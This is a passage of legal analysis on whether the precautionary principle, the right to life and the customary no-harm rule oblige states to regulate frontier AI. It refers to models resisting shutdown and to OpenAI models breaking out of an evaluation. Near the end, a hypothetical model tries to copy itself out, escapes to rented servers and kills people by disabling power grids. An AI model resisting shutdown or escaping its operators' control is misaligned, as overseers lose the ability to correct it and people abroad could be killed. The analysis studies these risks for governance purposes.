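Some AI catastrophes would fall within even the narrow reading. If an AI system raised a false alarm that led to nuclear war, or helped someone design a pathogen that destroyed crops and wildlife, the environmental damage would be vast. Precaution might require a government to keep AI out of nuclear command or to restrict a model's help with biology. The narrow reading would not cover a permanent loss of human control that left the natural world intact.

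### Permission, duty or proof of safety

Lawyers disagree about how much the precautionary principle demands, even where it clearly applies. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, refers to continuing uncertainty about the principle's meaning and application. The weakest reading permits a state to regulate, a stronger one requires it to, and the strongest requires the developer to prove that its product is safe.

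The reading that the principle permits states to act has the firmest support. The international lawyer James Crawford wrote that the principle can justify regulation when there is no clear evidence about a particular risk. The WTO's Appellate Body took a similar view in 2001, when it upheld a French ban on asbestos that Canada had challenged. It held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources.

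Suppose a company wants to release a frontier model (one of the most capable), and a few respected researchers believe it could evade its operators' control. On the permissive reading, a government could block the release until after further tests. If the company's home state complained that this broke a trade agreement, the government could cite those researchers, even if most of their colleagues disagreed. It would still have to show that it wasn't using safety as a pretext to protect its own companies. The government would also break no rule if it allowed the release without any tests.

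Under the stronger reading, that second government would be in breach. Druzin and colleagues rely on the word "shall" in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and on two opinions of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) that treat precaution as obligatory. In both opinions, however, the obligation depended on a treaty regime. In 2011 ITLOS said that mining regulations had turned the Declaration's "non-binding statement" into a binding obligation. It also described precaution as an integral part of sponsoring states' duty of due diligence. In 2024 it found precaution implicit in the law of the sea convention because the convention's definition of pollution includes potential harm. No AI treaty in force has comparable wording on extinction.

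The tribunal's seabed chamber saw "a trend" towards making precaution part of customary international law, which does not yet make it a binding rule. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) classed precaution among the "guiding principles" for interpreting and applying other rules. A lawyer arguing that a state must regulate AI therefore needs to invoke a separate duty, such as the duty to protect life or to prevent harm to other states, and use precaution to interpret it.

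If such a duty applied, it would leave governments considerable choice. A state would have to investigate plausible dangers and take appropriate measures, but not necessarily ban a model. Under Principle 15, states should act "according to their capabilities", which the seabed chamber interpreted as the scientific knowledge and technical capacity available to each state. By that standard, the United States and China would have to do far more about frontier models than a country with no AI industry.

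Cooperation may be the easiest part of a precautionary duty to establish. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. The tribunal refused, but ruled that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and devise ways to deal with them. An equivalent order on AI would allow a model to stay in service but require its home state to share safety findings with its neighbours.

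Under the strongest reading of the precautionary principle, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because AI companies know most about their own products. They cite the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 General Assembly resolution under which activities should not proceed when their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Similarly, under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that this would not endanger health or marine life. Druzin and colleagues concede that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support.

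They nevertheless argue that governments should not authorise AI products until they fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. Nobody could meet that standard today. The UN's scientific panel reported in July 2026 that there is no reliable way to keep control over highly autonomous systems, and researchers cannot fully explain how even ordinary language models work. Taken literally, the rule would keep almost every advanced model off the market.

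A lower standard of proof would be more practical. Medicines regulators make companies test drugs, but they approve a drug when its benefits outweigh its known risks, often before anyone fully understands how it works. SB 1047 would have taken a similar approach to AI by requiring developers to assess a model before release and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Volker Türk's call in September 2026 for "cast-iron guarantees", reported by The Nightly, suggests a standard much closer to the one Druzin and colleagues want.

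| Reading of the principle | Before a frontier model's release | If the state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Permits regulation | The state may delay or restrict the model on the basis of a credible minority opinion | No breach |
| Requires regulation | The state must assess plausible risks and take appropriate measures | Breach, if a binding duty covers the harm |
| Requires proof of safety | The developer must show that the model meets the safety standard | Breach, if the state allows release without that proof |

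A rule about release would also come too late for some dangers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did so during an evaluation. To prevent a similar escape by a more dangerous system, a government would need to set conditions for training and internal testing, whichever reading it adopted.

### Who has to prove the danger

In the leading case on the burden of proof, Argentina sued Uruguay for allowing a company to build a pulp mill on the river that forms their border. Argentina argued that the 1975 treaty governing the river took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove the mill would not cause significant damage. It argued that, at the least, the two states should share the burden equally.

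In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, the ICJ (2010) applied its usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty governing the river, but not that it shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. Argentina proved that Uruguay had failed to inform it and negotiate properly before construction, but did not prove, among other things, that Uruguay had refused to coordinate measures to protect the river's ecological balance.

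A state that sued over another country's frontier model would have to prove the danger, although most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued for shifting the burden of proof because the party creating a threat often holds the information about it. The majority in *Pulp Mills* offered a partial remedy by saying that the respondent should cooperate in providing evidence in its possession. That helps only if the respondent government has the evidence, and a government that has never required safety tests may have none.

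Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, one of the judges in the case, objected to the court's caution. In the *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, he complained that the court had declined, "for reasons which escape my comprehension", to discuss principles of environmental law, including precaution, that both parties had invoked. His later commentary on Principle 15 is one of Druzin and colleagues' main sources for a duty to act. Separate opinions can influence later courts, but they do not state the law as the majority found it. The stronger readings of the principle are less convincing because they rely so much on separate and dissenting opinions.

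*Pulp Mills* concerns only proof between two states in court, so each government remains free to decide what companies must prove to its own regulators. A parliament could require AI developers to demonstrate safety before release, as it already does for drug makers, without changing international law. States could also reverse the burden of proof by treaty, as they did for radioactive waste in the north-east Atlantic. The court noted that nothing in the 1975 treaty placed the burden equally on both parties, so clearer wording might have changed the result.

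### Certain benefits against uncertain harm

Some critics believe that a duty of precaution would do more harm than good. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2022 that there was "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at that time. In his view, AI's benefits were large and certain, while experts disagreed about whether the existential danger was real. He thought regulators should wait because they would know more later. He also asked why anyone should discount the benefits of innovation more heavily than its risks.

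Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, in 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warned that precautionary rules would slow the adoption of AI and weaken economic growth, competitiveness and social progress. They argued that such rules often respond to exaggerated fears, and that existing or more targeted laws could deal with the real problems.

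Waiting makes sense when a government can correct its mistakes. If regulators are slow to notice that a bank's software treats borrowers unfairly, they can still change the rules and compensate the victims, but they could do neither after extinction. McGinnis's description of the evidence is also out of date, because he wrote before models had resisted shutdown or broken out of test environments. But AI has become much more useful since then, so an unnecessary restriction would now do more harm.

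AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) objects on more technical grounds that risk frameworks derived from precaution were designed for older "big data" systems and are a poor fit for generative models such as ChatGPT. It recommends regulating applications case by case. This would work well for a medical chatbot, whose dangers depend on how doctors and patients use it, but it would not help with a model that escapes during testing, before it has any application to regulate.

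Comparing costs and benefits doesn't necessarily favour inaction either. Suppose a government values each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators usually assume. The lives of the world's 8.3 billion people would then be valued at $8.3 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A safety rule that cost $1 billion would be worth its cost if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 8 million. To reject such a rule on cost-benefit grounds, McGinnis would have to show that the reduction was smaller than that.

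Nobody can show this or the opposite. The rule would be worth $8.3 trillion if it reduced the risk by one in a thousand, but only $8.3 million if it reduced the risk by one in a billion. Published odds of an AI catastrophe are expressions of confidence and cannot narrow this range much. The calculation can therefore justify almost any policy, so it gives legislators little guidance.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. He thought that "a large margin of safety" made sense in such cases and that regulators needed less evidence than usual. This was an exception to his general criticism of precaution, for which the book is best known. He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing because regulation and inaction both carry risks,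 so the principle forbids both. Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation who cite Sunstein tend to overlook this exception.

Sunstein's principle is a good reply to the claim that regulators should wait for scientists to agree, but it is less helpful for choosing between policies that each risk catastrophe. If one country stopped its developers, a less careful rival might build the dangerous system first. A long pause could also delay medicines or defences against pandemics. Similarly, a ban on solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, would avoid the technique's dangers but might expose people to more warming. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) examines how competing interpretations of the customary duty of prevention would affect the governance of that technology. For AI, Sunstein's principle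 supports an agreement among the leading states more strongly than a ban by only one of them.

Druzin and colleagues also answer the critics by pointing to the text of Principle 15, which refers to "cost-effective measures" and doesn't mention weighing costs against benefits. A cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a chosen goal. If outside testing at $50 million and a moratorium at $50 billion would reduce the risk equally, the government should choose testing. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government would also have to decide whether the reduction was worth $50 million. The European Commission took a similar position in 2000, when it said that regulators could not judge the proportionality of a precautionary measure by economic cost-benefit analysis alone. In *Artegodan*, the EU court gave health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

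The distinction removes one objection to precaution, but Principle 15 refers only to cost-effective measures, which limits what it could require. A government can call a measure cost-effective only if it has some reason to think the measure works, and there is little evidence yet about which AI rules reduce the risk of catastrophe. The case is strongest for inexpensive measures that would also produce that evidence, such as independent testing, incident reports and the exchange of safety findings between states. It is much weaker for a long moratorium, which would be enormously expensive and whose effect would depend on whether other countries joined.

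## Does the right to life oblige states to prevent an AI catastrophe?

Almost every state has a binding duty to protect human life, including from private companies, and this duty already covers some dangers from AI. Druzin and colleagues argue that it also covers the uncertain risk of human extinction, because precaution makes up for the lack of firm evidence. Human rights bodies have accepted parts of this argument in environmental cases, but they usually expect a better-established threat. No international human rights court has jurisdiction over the United States or China.

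### The duty not to kill and the duty to protect

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every human being an inherent right to life, requires states to protect that right by law, and bans arbitrary killing. More than 170 states are parties, including the United States, which ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The European, American and African human rights treaties protect life in similar terms. Druzin and colleagues also regard the right as customary law, which would bind China too. Few dispute that custom bans arbitrary killing, but it is less clear how far it requires states to prevent deaths that others may cause.

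The ban on arbitrary killing applies to a state's own conduct. A killing is generally arbitrary if it lacks a legal basis, is unnecessary or is disproportionate. Druzin and colleagues argue that no research or defence goal could justify a state AI programme that led to human extinction. They are surely right, but they judge the programme by its outcome, and officials have to decide whether to run it before they know the outcome.

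Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and human rights treaties don't bind companies directly. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid harming people's rights, but the principles aren't legally binding. If a company's system escaped and killed people, the main issue under the covenant would be whether the state had done enough to prevent the deaths.

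The UN Human Rights Committee, the 18 independent experts who monitor the covenant, adopted *General comment No. 36* in 2018. It interprets the right to life as requiring states to exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, including threats from private companies. Under the comment, states must take reasonable measures but need not take ones that would burden them disproportionately, and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The comment is not binding, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it gives "great weight" to the committee's interpretations.

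Parts of the comment apply to AI whether or not it is expected to cause extinction. States should plan for "massive cyberattacks" that disrupt essential services. They must also take all necessary measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors. If a government knew that a model gave expert help with engineering a pathogen and still let the developer release the model to anyone, its decision would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The committee also thinks states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life. This is close to the reversed burden of proof that Druzin and colleagues want for AI in general, but it covers only weapons.

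### The argument for covering extinction

Druzin and colleagues first point out that a threat to life need not come from a person. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible after mudslides killed at least eight people in the Caucasus town of Tyrnauz. The authorities had not repaired a damaged protective dam or set up a warning system, although specialists had asked for both. Druzin and colleagues reason that if a state must protect people from mudslides, it must also protect them from an AI system that nobody controls.

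They next argue that the duty covers uncertain threats, citing *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). A father and son brought the case to the European Court of Human Rights after a cyanide spill from a gold-processing plant near their home in Baia Mare. The court could not establish that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma. But, relying partly on the precautionary principle, it found that Romania had failed to assess the risks properly and inform residents. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in a 2017 advisory opinion, saying that states must act with precaution to protect life where the environment may suffer serious and irreversible damage.

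These authorities support a duty to investigate risks, but they are weaker evidence of a duty to prevent extinction by AI. Mudslides had hit Tyrnauz for decades, and cyanide was known to be poisonous. The court decided *Tătar* under the right to private and family life, not the right to life. The Inter-American opinion concerns environmental damage, as does the paragraph of the general comment under which states should give "due regard" to precaution.

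Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life must be effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who said that states cannot wait until the last minute and must deal with the causes of a violation. This is a good reason to apply the duty before a disaster, but officials still have to identify a foreseeable cause.

If the duty applies, the European court's decisions on dangerous activities indicate what it requires. States must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and make operators take practical measures to protect people. For AI, Druzin and colleagues infer that states must continually assess risks and maintain a legal framework that deters threats to life. They leave the details of regulation to others. A government might reasonably require a developer to get a licence before training a very capable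 model, to secure the model against theft, and to let inspectors supervise internal tests.

Druzin and colleagues also want states to investigate and prosecute those responsible when an AI system kills people. They argue that developers who know they cannot predict a system's behaviour, and go ahead despite a grave risk, should bear more responsibility. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European court found that token punishment is not enough. A methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip had killed 39 people two years after experts warned of the danger. Turkish courts fined two mayors the equivalent of less than €10 each, then suspended the fines. Prosecution would be no use after extinction, but the prospect of it might make developers more careful.

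### How real and how close the threat must be

The European court's usual test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. The court held that the police had a duty to act only if they knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. Druzin and colleagues consider this test too narrow for threats to society at large. Their objection is fair, since the court does not require an identified victim in cases on dangerous industries. But the court has been strict about remote risks of industrial disaster. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station challenged the renewal of its licence and lost their claim to a court hearing because they had not shown a specific and imminent danger.

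The UN Human Rights Committee considers threats further in the future. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, Ioane Teitiota argued that New Zealand had violated his right to life by sending him home to the Pacific island state of Kiribati, because rising seas would make it uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The committee considered the claim serious enough to examine. It accepted that when a whole country is at risk of disappearing under water, living conditions there could become incompatible with the right to life before the country is submerged. Teitiota lost because the committee found that Kiribati had time to protect its people with international help.

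Druzin and colleagues cite a similar case, *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), to show that a threat need not be imminent. Indigenous people from low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had not protected them from climate change. The committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, but its majority found no violation of the right to life. The islanders won on their rights to home and family life and to their culture. Both cases show that a complaint about a distant threat can be admissible, but neither complaint succeeded under Article 6.

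The reasoning in *Teitiota* could support either side in a case about AI. A government could argue that it still has time to make AI safe. An applicant could reply that Kiribati could build defences as the sea rose, whereas an AI system that escaped control might remove any later chance to correct the mistake. That reply is persuasive only if the loss of control is foreseeable. The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models makes a temporary loss of control foreseeable, though not a permanent one, so a state could hardly justify having no rules on containment.

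The European Court of Human Rights restated its position in April 2024 in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*. It said that the right to life applies to climate change only if the threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time and connection to the applicant. It then decided the case under the right to private and family life, finding that Switzerland had not set adequate limits on its emissions. The judges could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and on targets that Switzerland had accepted. The UN's scientific panel on AI has not yet provided comparable evidence, and states have not agreed on equivalent targets for AI.

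### Who counts as a victim

International human rights bodies generally hear complaints only from victims, which is a problem when a danger threatens everyone equally. In the early 1990s more than 6,000 Dutch residents complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about plans to station nuclear-armed cruise missiles in the Netherlands. In *E.W. v. the Netherlands* (1993), the committee rejected the complaint because the preparations did not imminently threaten the residents' right to life. An AI extinction claim is similar in that a single event might kill everyone but nobody can show that it is about to happen.

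The Swiss climate case offers a way round this obstacle. Four elderly women told the European court that heatwaves endangered their health, but the court found that none of them was exposed severely enough to count as a victim. It accepted a complaint from their association, which had more than 2,000 members. It reasoned that climate change is a common concern of humankind, and that associations may be the only practical way for people to defend their interests against it. The same reasoning could apply to AI, though the court made this exception specifically for climate change. An individual who complained about the risk of extinction from AI would probably fail, because everyone is equally exposed to it.

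### People in other countries

A state's human rights duties normally extend to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets jurisdiction more broadly and holds that states must regulate activities on their territory, including those of companies, that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the lives of people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in 2017, when it said that states can be responsible for significant cross-border harm from activities they effectively control. On this reading, the United States would owe a duty to people in Kenya whom an American AI model endangered. The American government, however, has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects only people who are both on a state's territory and under its jurisdiction.

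The European court is also unwilling to go that far. In *Duarte Agostinho*, the second of the 2024 climate cases, six young people from Portugal complained about emissions from Portugal and 32 other states. The court rejected the claim against Portugal because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. It dismissed the claims against the other 32 because the applicants were not within those states' jurisdiction. It feared that a wider rule would turn the European Convention on Human Rights into a global climate treaty. By the same reasoning, someone in Lisbon probably couldn't bring a case against Britain for failing to regulate Google DeepMind, the London AI company.

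Someone in London could still try to bring a complaint. Extinction would also kill people in the developer's own country, so the limit on jurisdiction affects who may complain more than whether the duty exists. The limit most hurts people in countries without an AI industry, whose own governments have no power over the developers. For them, the duties that states owe one another may matter more than human rights.

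### People who have not been born

Much of the philosophical concern about extinction is for the future generations who would never exist. The general comment mentions the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life, but only when discussing the environment and development. In the Swiss case, the European court considered future generations when explaining why governments must act promptly, but it held that the convention's legal duties are owed to people now alive. Germany's constitutional court similarly held in 2021 that people not yet born do not have fundamental rights, although the state has a general constitutional duty to protect the natural foundations of life for them. The Inter-American court went further in a 2025 advisory opinion and recognised a collective right to a healthy climate for present and future generations.

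The right to life also does not cover the future that extinction would prevent, which for Ord is a large part of what makes a catastrophe existential. Someone born in 2100 into a ruined climate could say that earlier governments had harmed them, but if humanity died out in 2050, nobody would be born in 2100 to have a right to life. In the case of extinction, the right therefore protects only the 8.3 billion people alive today, and it would apply to the death of 10% of humanity in much the same way as to the death of everyone.

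The right to life also applies poorly to a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The general comment includes a right to "a life with dignity", but an applicant would have a better argument under other parts of the covenant, such as a people's right to self-determination or citizens' right to take part in public affairs.

### The attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider

Plaintiffs sued over the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN started up in September 2008, because they feared it would create microscopic black holes that could swallow the Earth. Most physicists replied that any such black holes would evaporate at once, and that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in the atmosphere throughout the planet's history without harming it.

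The first suits failed before any judge had to rule on the physics. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts that a Swiss court dismissed one because CERN has treaty immunity in its host countries. Tan (2008) explains that another group asked the European Court of Human Rights for an emergency order, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life. The court refused in a short e-mail without giving reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported at the time that the court still had to rule on the alleged violation of the right to life.

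In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, and demanded an environmental impact statement. According to Tan, the government argued, among other things, that an injury to the whole world was not personal to the plaintiffs. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case without ruling on that point. She acknowledged a real "disagreement among scientists" but found that American funding did not bring the project under the environmental statute, and she thought the dispute belonged in the political process. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that the appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, adding that the US government did not control the collider.

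These obstacles would be smaller in a case about AI, because AI companies have no treaty immunity and the United States has clear authority over developers on its territory.

The fullest legal answer came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG (2010). A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, wanted Germany to use its membership to limit the collider's energy. She claimed that in the worst case the planet might have less than five years left. The court accepted much of the law on her side:

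- the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers the state's duty to protect life;
- harm on an "apocalyptic" scale must be practically excluded, judged by the current state of science and technology;
- if scientists discuss such harm as a comprehensible possibility, or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions, and must refrain from the activity if it is taking part itself.

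The claimant lost because she had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen. The court held that a claimant must do this even when the predicted harm is the destruction of the Earth, since otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by predicting a large enough catastrophe. The state also did not have to disprove every warning by experiment. Even the minority of scientists who thought the disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while the majority considered them refuted. The judges contrasted this with their earlier cases on nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and disputed only whether engineers could contain it.

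An AI claim would lie somewhere between the two. Researchers have a coherent account of why a capable system might resist control, and laboratory tests have produced some of the behaviour it predicts. The UN's panel shares their concern about control, whereas most physicists thought the collider was safe. Cosmic rays had also already produced similar collisions in nature without causing a catastrophe, and AI has no equivalent natural precedent. An applicant would have a reasonable chance of providing the coherent warning the German court required, at least about loss of control.

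Winning would be much harder, because the BVerfG leaves disputed scientific judgements to the government if officials have used the available sources and assessed the risk responsibly. It finds a violation only if the state has taken no protective measures, or if its measures are wholly unsuitable or fall far short of their aim. Germany could point to the EU AI Act as a protective measure. Its position would be weaker if the German government helped to build a frontier model, because the court's stricter rule for a state's own participation might then apply.

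In 2012 another German court, an appeal court in Münster, rejected a further claim by relying on CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. Johnson had suggested that judges who can't settle the science should examine how it was produced, much as Arvidsson proposes. Johnson also named intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to the next such case.

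Johnson also explains why courts seldom prohibit an activity merely because it is unsafe. Before an accident, the injury is uncertain, and safety is usually a matter for regulators. In his view, an injunction would have been easy to obtain if an authority had set binding standards for particle accelerators and CERN had broken them. This points to a limit on right-to-life claims, since judges are better at enforcing safety rules than at deciding without them how safe an experiment must be.

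### Where a case could go

The table shows the main places where someone could bring a claim that a state had failed to protect life from AI.

| Body | Who can complain | Against the US or China? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee | Individuals, if the state has accepted such complaints | Neither has accepted them | Non-binding findings; requests for interim protection |
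| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals, groups and states | No | Binding judgments, compensation, interim measures |
| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Individuals and groups | US only | Recommendations |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | The commission and states | No | Binding judgments with detailed orders; advisory opinions |
| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | The African Commission and states; individuals in a few countries | No | Binding judgments and orders |
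| National courts | Depends on national law | Each country's own courts | Depends on national law |

The United States allows other states to complain about it to the UN committee if they accept such complaints themselves. States have shown no interest in using this procedure, and its outcome would not be binding. Individuals can file petitions against the United States with the Inter-American Commission, but one precedent is discouraging. In 2005 Inuit people from Alaska and Canada filed a petition blaming American greenhouse gas emissions for damage to their way of life, and the commission declined to process it the following year.

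Even a binding judgment might leave the choice of measures to the government. In the Swiss climate case, the European court found a violation but did not tell Switzerland how much to cut its emissions. Similarly, a judgment on AI would probably require a state to assess the danger and adopt effective rules, but not to ban a particular model. Courts can issue emergency orders more quickly, but normally only when there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm.

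National courts can be bolder. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut the country's emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, relying on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. This is the best precedent for using the right to life against a global danger, though the judges took the 25% figure from targets with wide scientific and international support. Americans could not easily bring a similar claim under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because the United States ratified it with a declaration that its main provisions are not directly enforceable in American courts.

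Families in the United States have sued AI companies over individual deaths linked to AI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product. Such claims don't require proof that a state failed in its duty, but they depend on a death that has already happened and cannot compel a government to regulate.

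## Does the duty not to harm other states cover dangerous AI development?

Under customary international law, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other countries. This duty, the no-harm rule, binds the United States and China without any treaty on AI, and it can apply to dangers that are unlikely but disastrous. There is a good case that it covers a company whose AI system could kill people abroad. But courts have applied the rule mostly to pollution, and whether it applies to software is unsettled.

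### From a smelter to the climate

The classic statement of the rule comes from *Trail Smelter*, an arbitration between the United States and Canada that ended in 1941. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible for the damage even though a private company ran the smelter.

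The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949) that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Albania, which must have known about the minefield, had not warned them. The case matters for AI because the court applied the duty to harm other than pollution.

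In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina's case against Uruguay, the court described the duty to prevent environmental harm as one of due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent harm, but it has not breached the duty if an accident happens anyway.

In the 2025 climate proceedings, the ICJ held that the duty not to harm other states applies even when many states and companies contribute to the harm and it is hard to identify any one state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as smoke from one smelter, and not a global process with countless sources. For the climate, it called the standard of care "stringent". Foster points out in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that the duty binds the United States even outside the Paris Agreement.

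AI systems can also have contributors in many countries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot harmed patients, the American developer's responsibility would be unsettled. The climate opinion makes it harder for the developer's home state to avoid its own duty by arguing that others contributed. But the court also relied on scientists' ability to calculate each state's share of emissions, and nobody has a comparable way to divide responsibility for a model's behaviour.

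### Harm to people rather than the environment

The 2025 opinion concerns environmental harm, but an AI attack on power grids could kill thousands of people without damaging the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state's responsibility for cross-border damage "clearly" extends to any threat to life that originates in its territory, including threats from AI. They rely mainly on the Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion, which also concerns the environment, so the extension is reasonable but less clear than they suggest.

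*Corfu Channel* supports them better, but states disagree about how far its principle applies to computers. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept a binding duty to act against harmful cyber operations launched from their territory. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has said that state practice does not yet establish such a specific rule for cyberspace, and Israel takes a similar view. In 2015 a UN group of government experts included the idea among its voluntary norms. A state accused of neglecting AI risks could therefore argue that governments have treated such care as good behaviour, not as a legal duty.

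### A low probability of disaster

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) gives the fullest account of what prevention requires. The articles aren't binding in themselves. The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them, and states have not concluded one since. But the ICJ quoted the commentary on the articles in its climate opinion, and they are a natural starting point for any claim about a dangerous technology.

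The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. "Significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious. The definition of risk ranges from a high probability of significant harm to "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", so it depends on probability and magnitude combined. The International Law Commission didn't adopt a formula as simple as multiplying the two, but multiplication illustrates the idea. A 1 in 10 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths both give an average of 100 deaths.

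The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, which comes close to a clause on global catastrophic risk. Unlike the researchers' definitions of that risk, the articles take probability into account. An activity with a very low probability of merely significant harm falls outside the duty. The Commission didn't specify how low the probability of disaster can be before the duty no longer applies, so a state could still argue that the chance of extinction by AI is too remote.

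### Whether software has "physical consequences"

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". According to the commentary, the Commission excluded harm from monetary, social and economic policies to keep the topic manageable. Under the commentary, the activity itself must have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. In its example, an accidental explosion is a consequence of stockpiling weapons, because the danger lies in the materials, but the use of those weapons in a war is not.

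On a narrow reading, these words exclude AI development. Training a model consists of calculations. The data centre has physical qualities, such as heat and noise, but these would not cause deaths abroad. If a terrorist used the model to design a virus, the harm would come from the terrorist's decision, just as the harm from a stored weapon comes from the decision to fire it. The articles would impose duties on the state where the terrorist grew the virus, because laboratory work is plainly a physical activity, but not on the state where the company trained the model.

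The limit can be read more broadly in light of its purpose. The Commission wanted to exclude cases like a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's economy, which is very different from a system that opens a dam or shuts down a hospital's power. Software runs on physical machines and can control others. If a model tends to escape its operators' control, the danger is also part of what the company has made, much like the explosive in the stockpile. The Commission also declined to list the covered activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date.

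The broader reading of the duty is convincing for accidents with machinery but much less so for misuse. This is awkward because experts worry at least as much about misuse as about accidents, and California's law covers both. A permanent loss of control that caused few deaths would be even harder to include, because its main effects would be political.

Even on the narrow reading, the customary duty might still apply, because the Commission limited the scope of its own articles and did not say that customary law has the same limit. If Britain accepted that the principle applied to computers, it could not have defeated a claim like *Corfu Channel* by showing that the danger in its territory was digital.

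### A model trained in one state and deaths in two others

Suppose a company in state A trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in industrial software. In testing, the model twice tries to copy itself to outside computers. The company repairs the test environment and carries on. State A is rich but has no AI regulator, so nobody informs the government. Months later the model escapes to rented servers in several countries. It disables power grids in midwinter, killing 40,000 people in state B and 10,000 in state C.

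B and C would need to show that the risk was foreseeable. Under the articles, the test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so A could not rely on its own ignorance. A also had a continuing duty to find out which activities on its territory were dangerous. The two escape attempts, the UN scientific panel's warnings and the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would help show that A should have foreseen a loss of control. The scale of the harm must also be foreseeable, and the best evidence of that would be the model's skill with industrial software.

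A would have a much better defence if careful tests had revealed nothing. The International Law Commission explains that harm doesn't by itself prove there was a foreseeable risk, and that a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. But whether a risk is foreseeable can change over time. The commentary gives the examples of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous and a structure whose weaknesses only later science reveals. Similarly, if researchers found a new way to elicit a model's dangerous abilities after its release, A would have to reassess the model.

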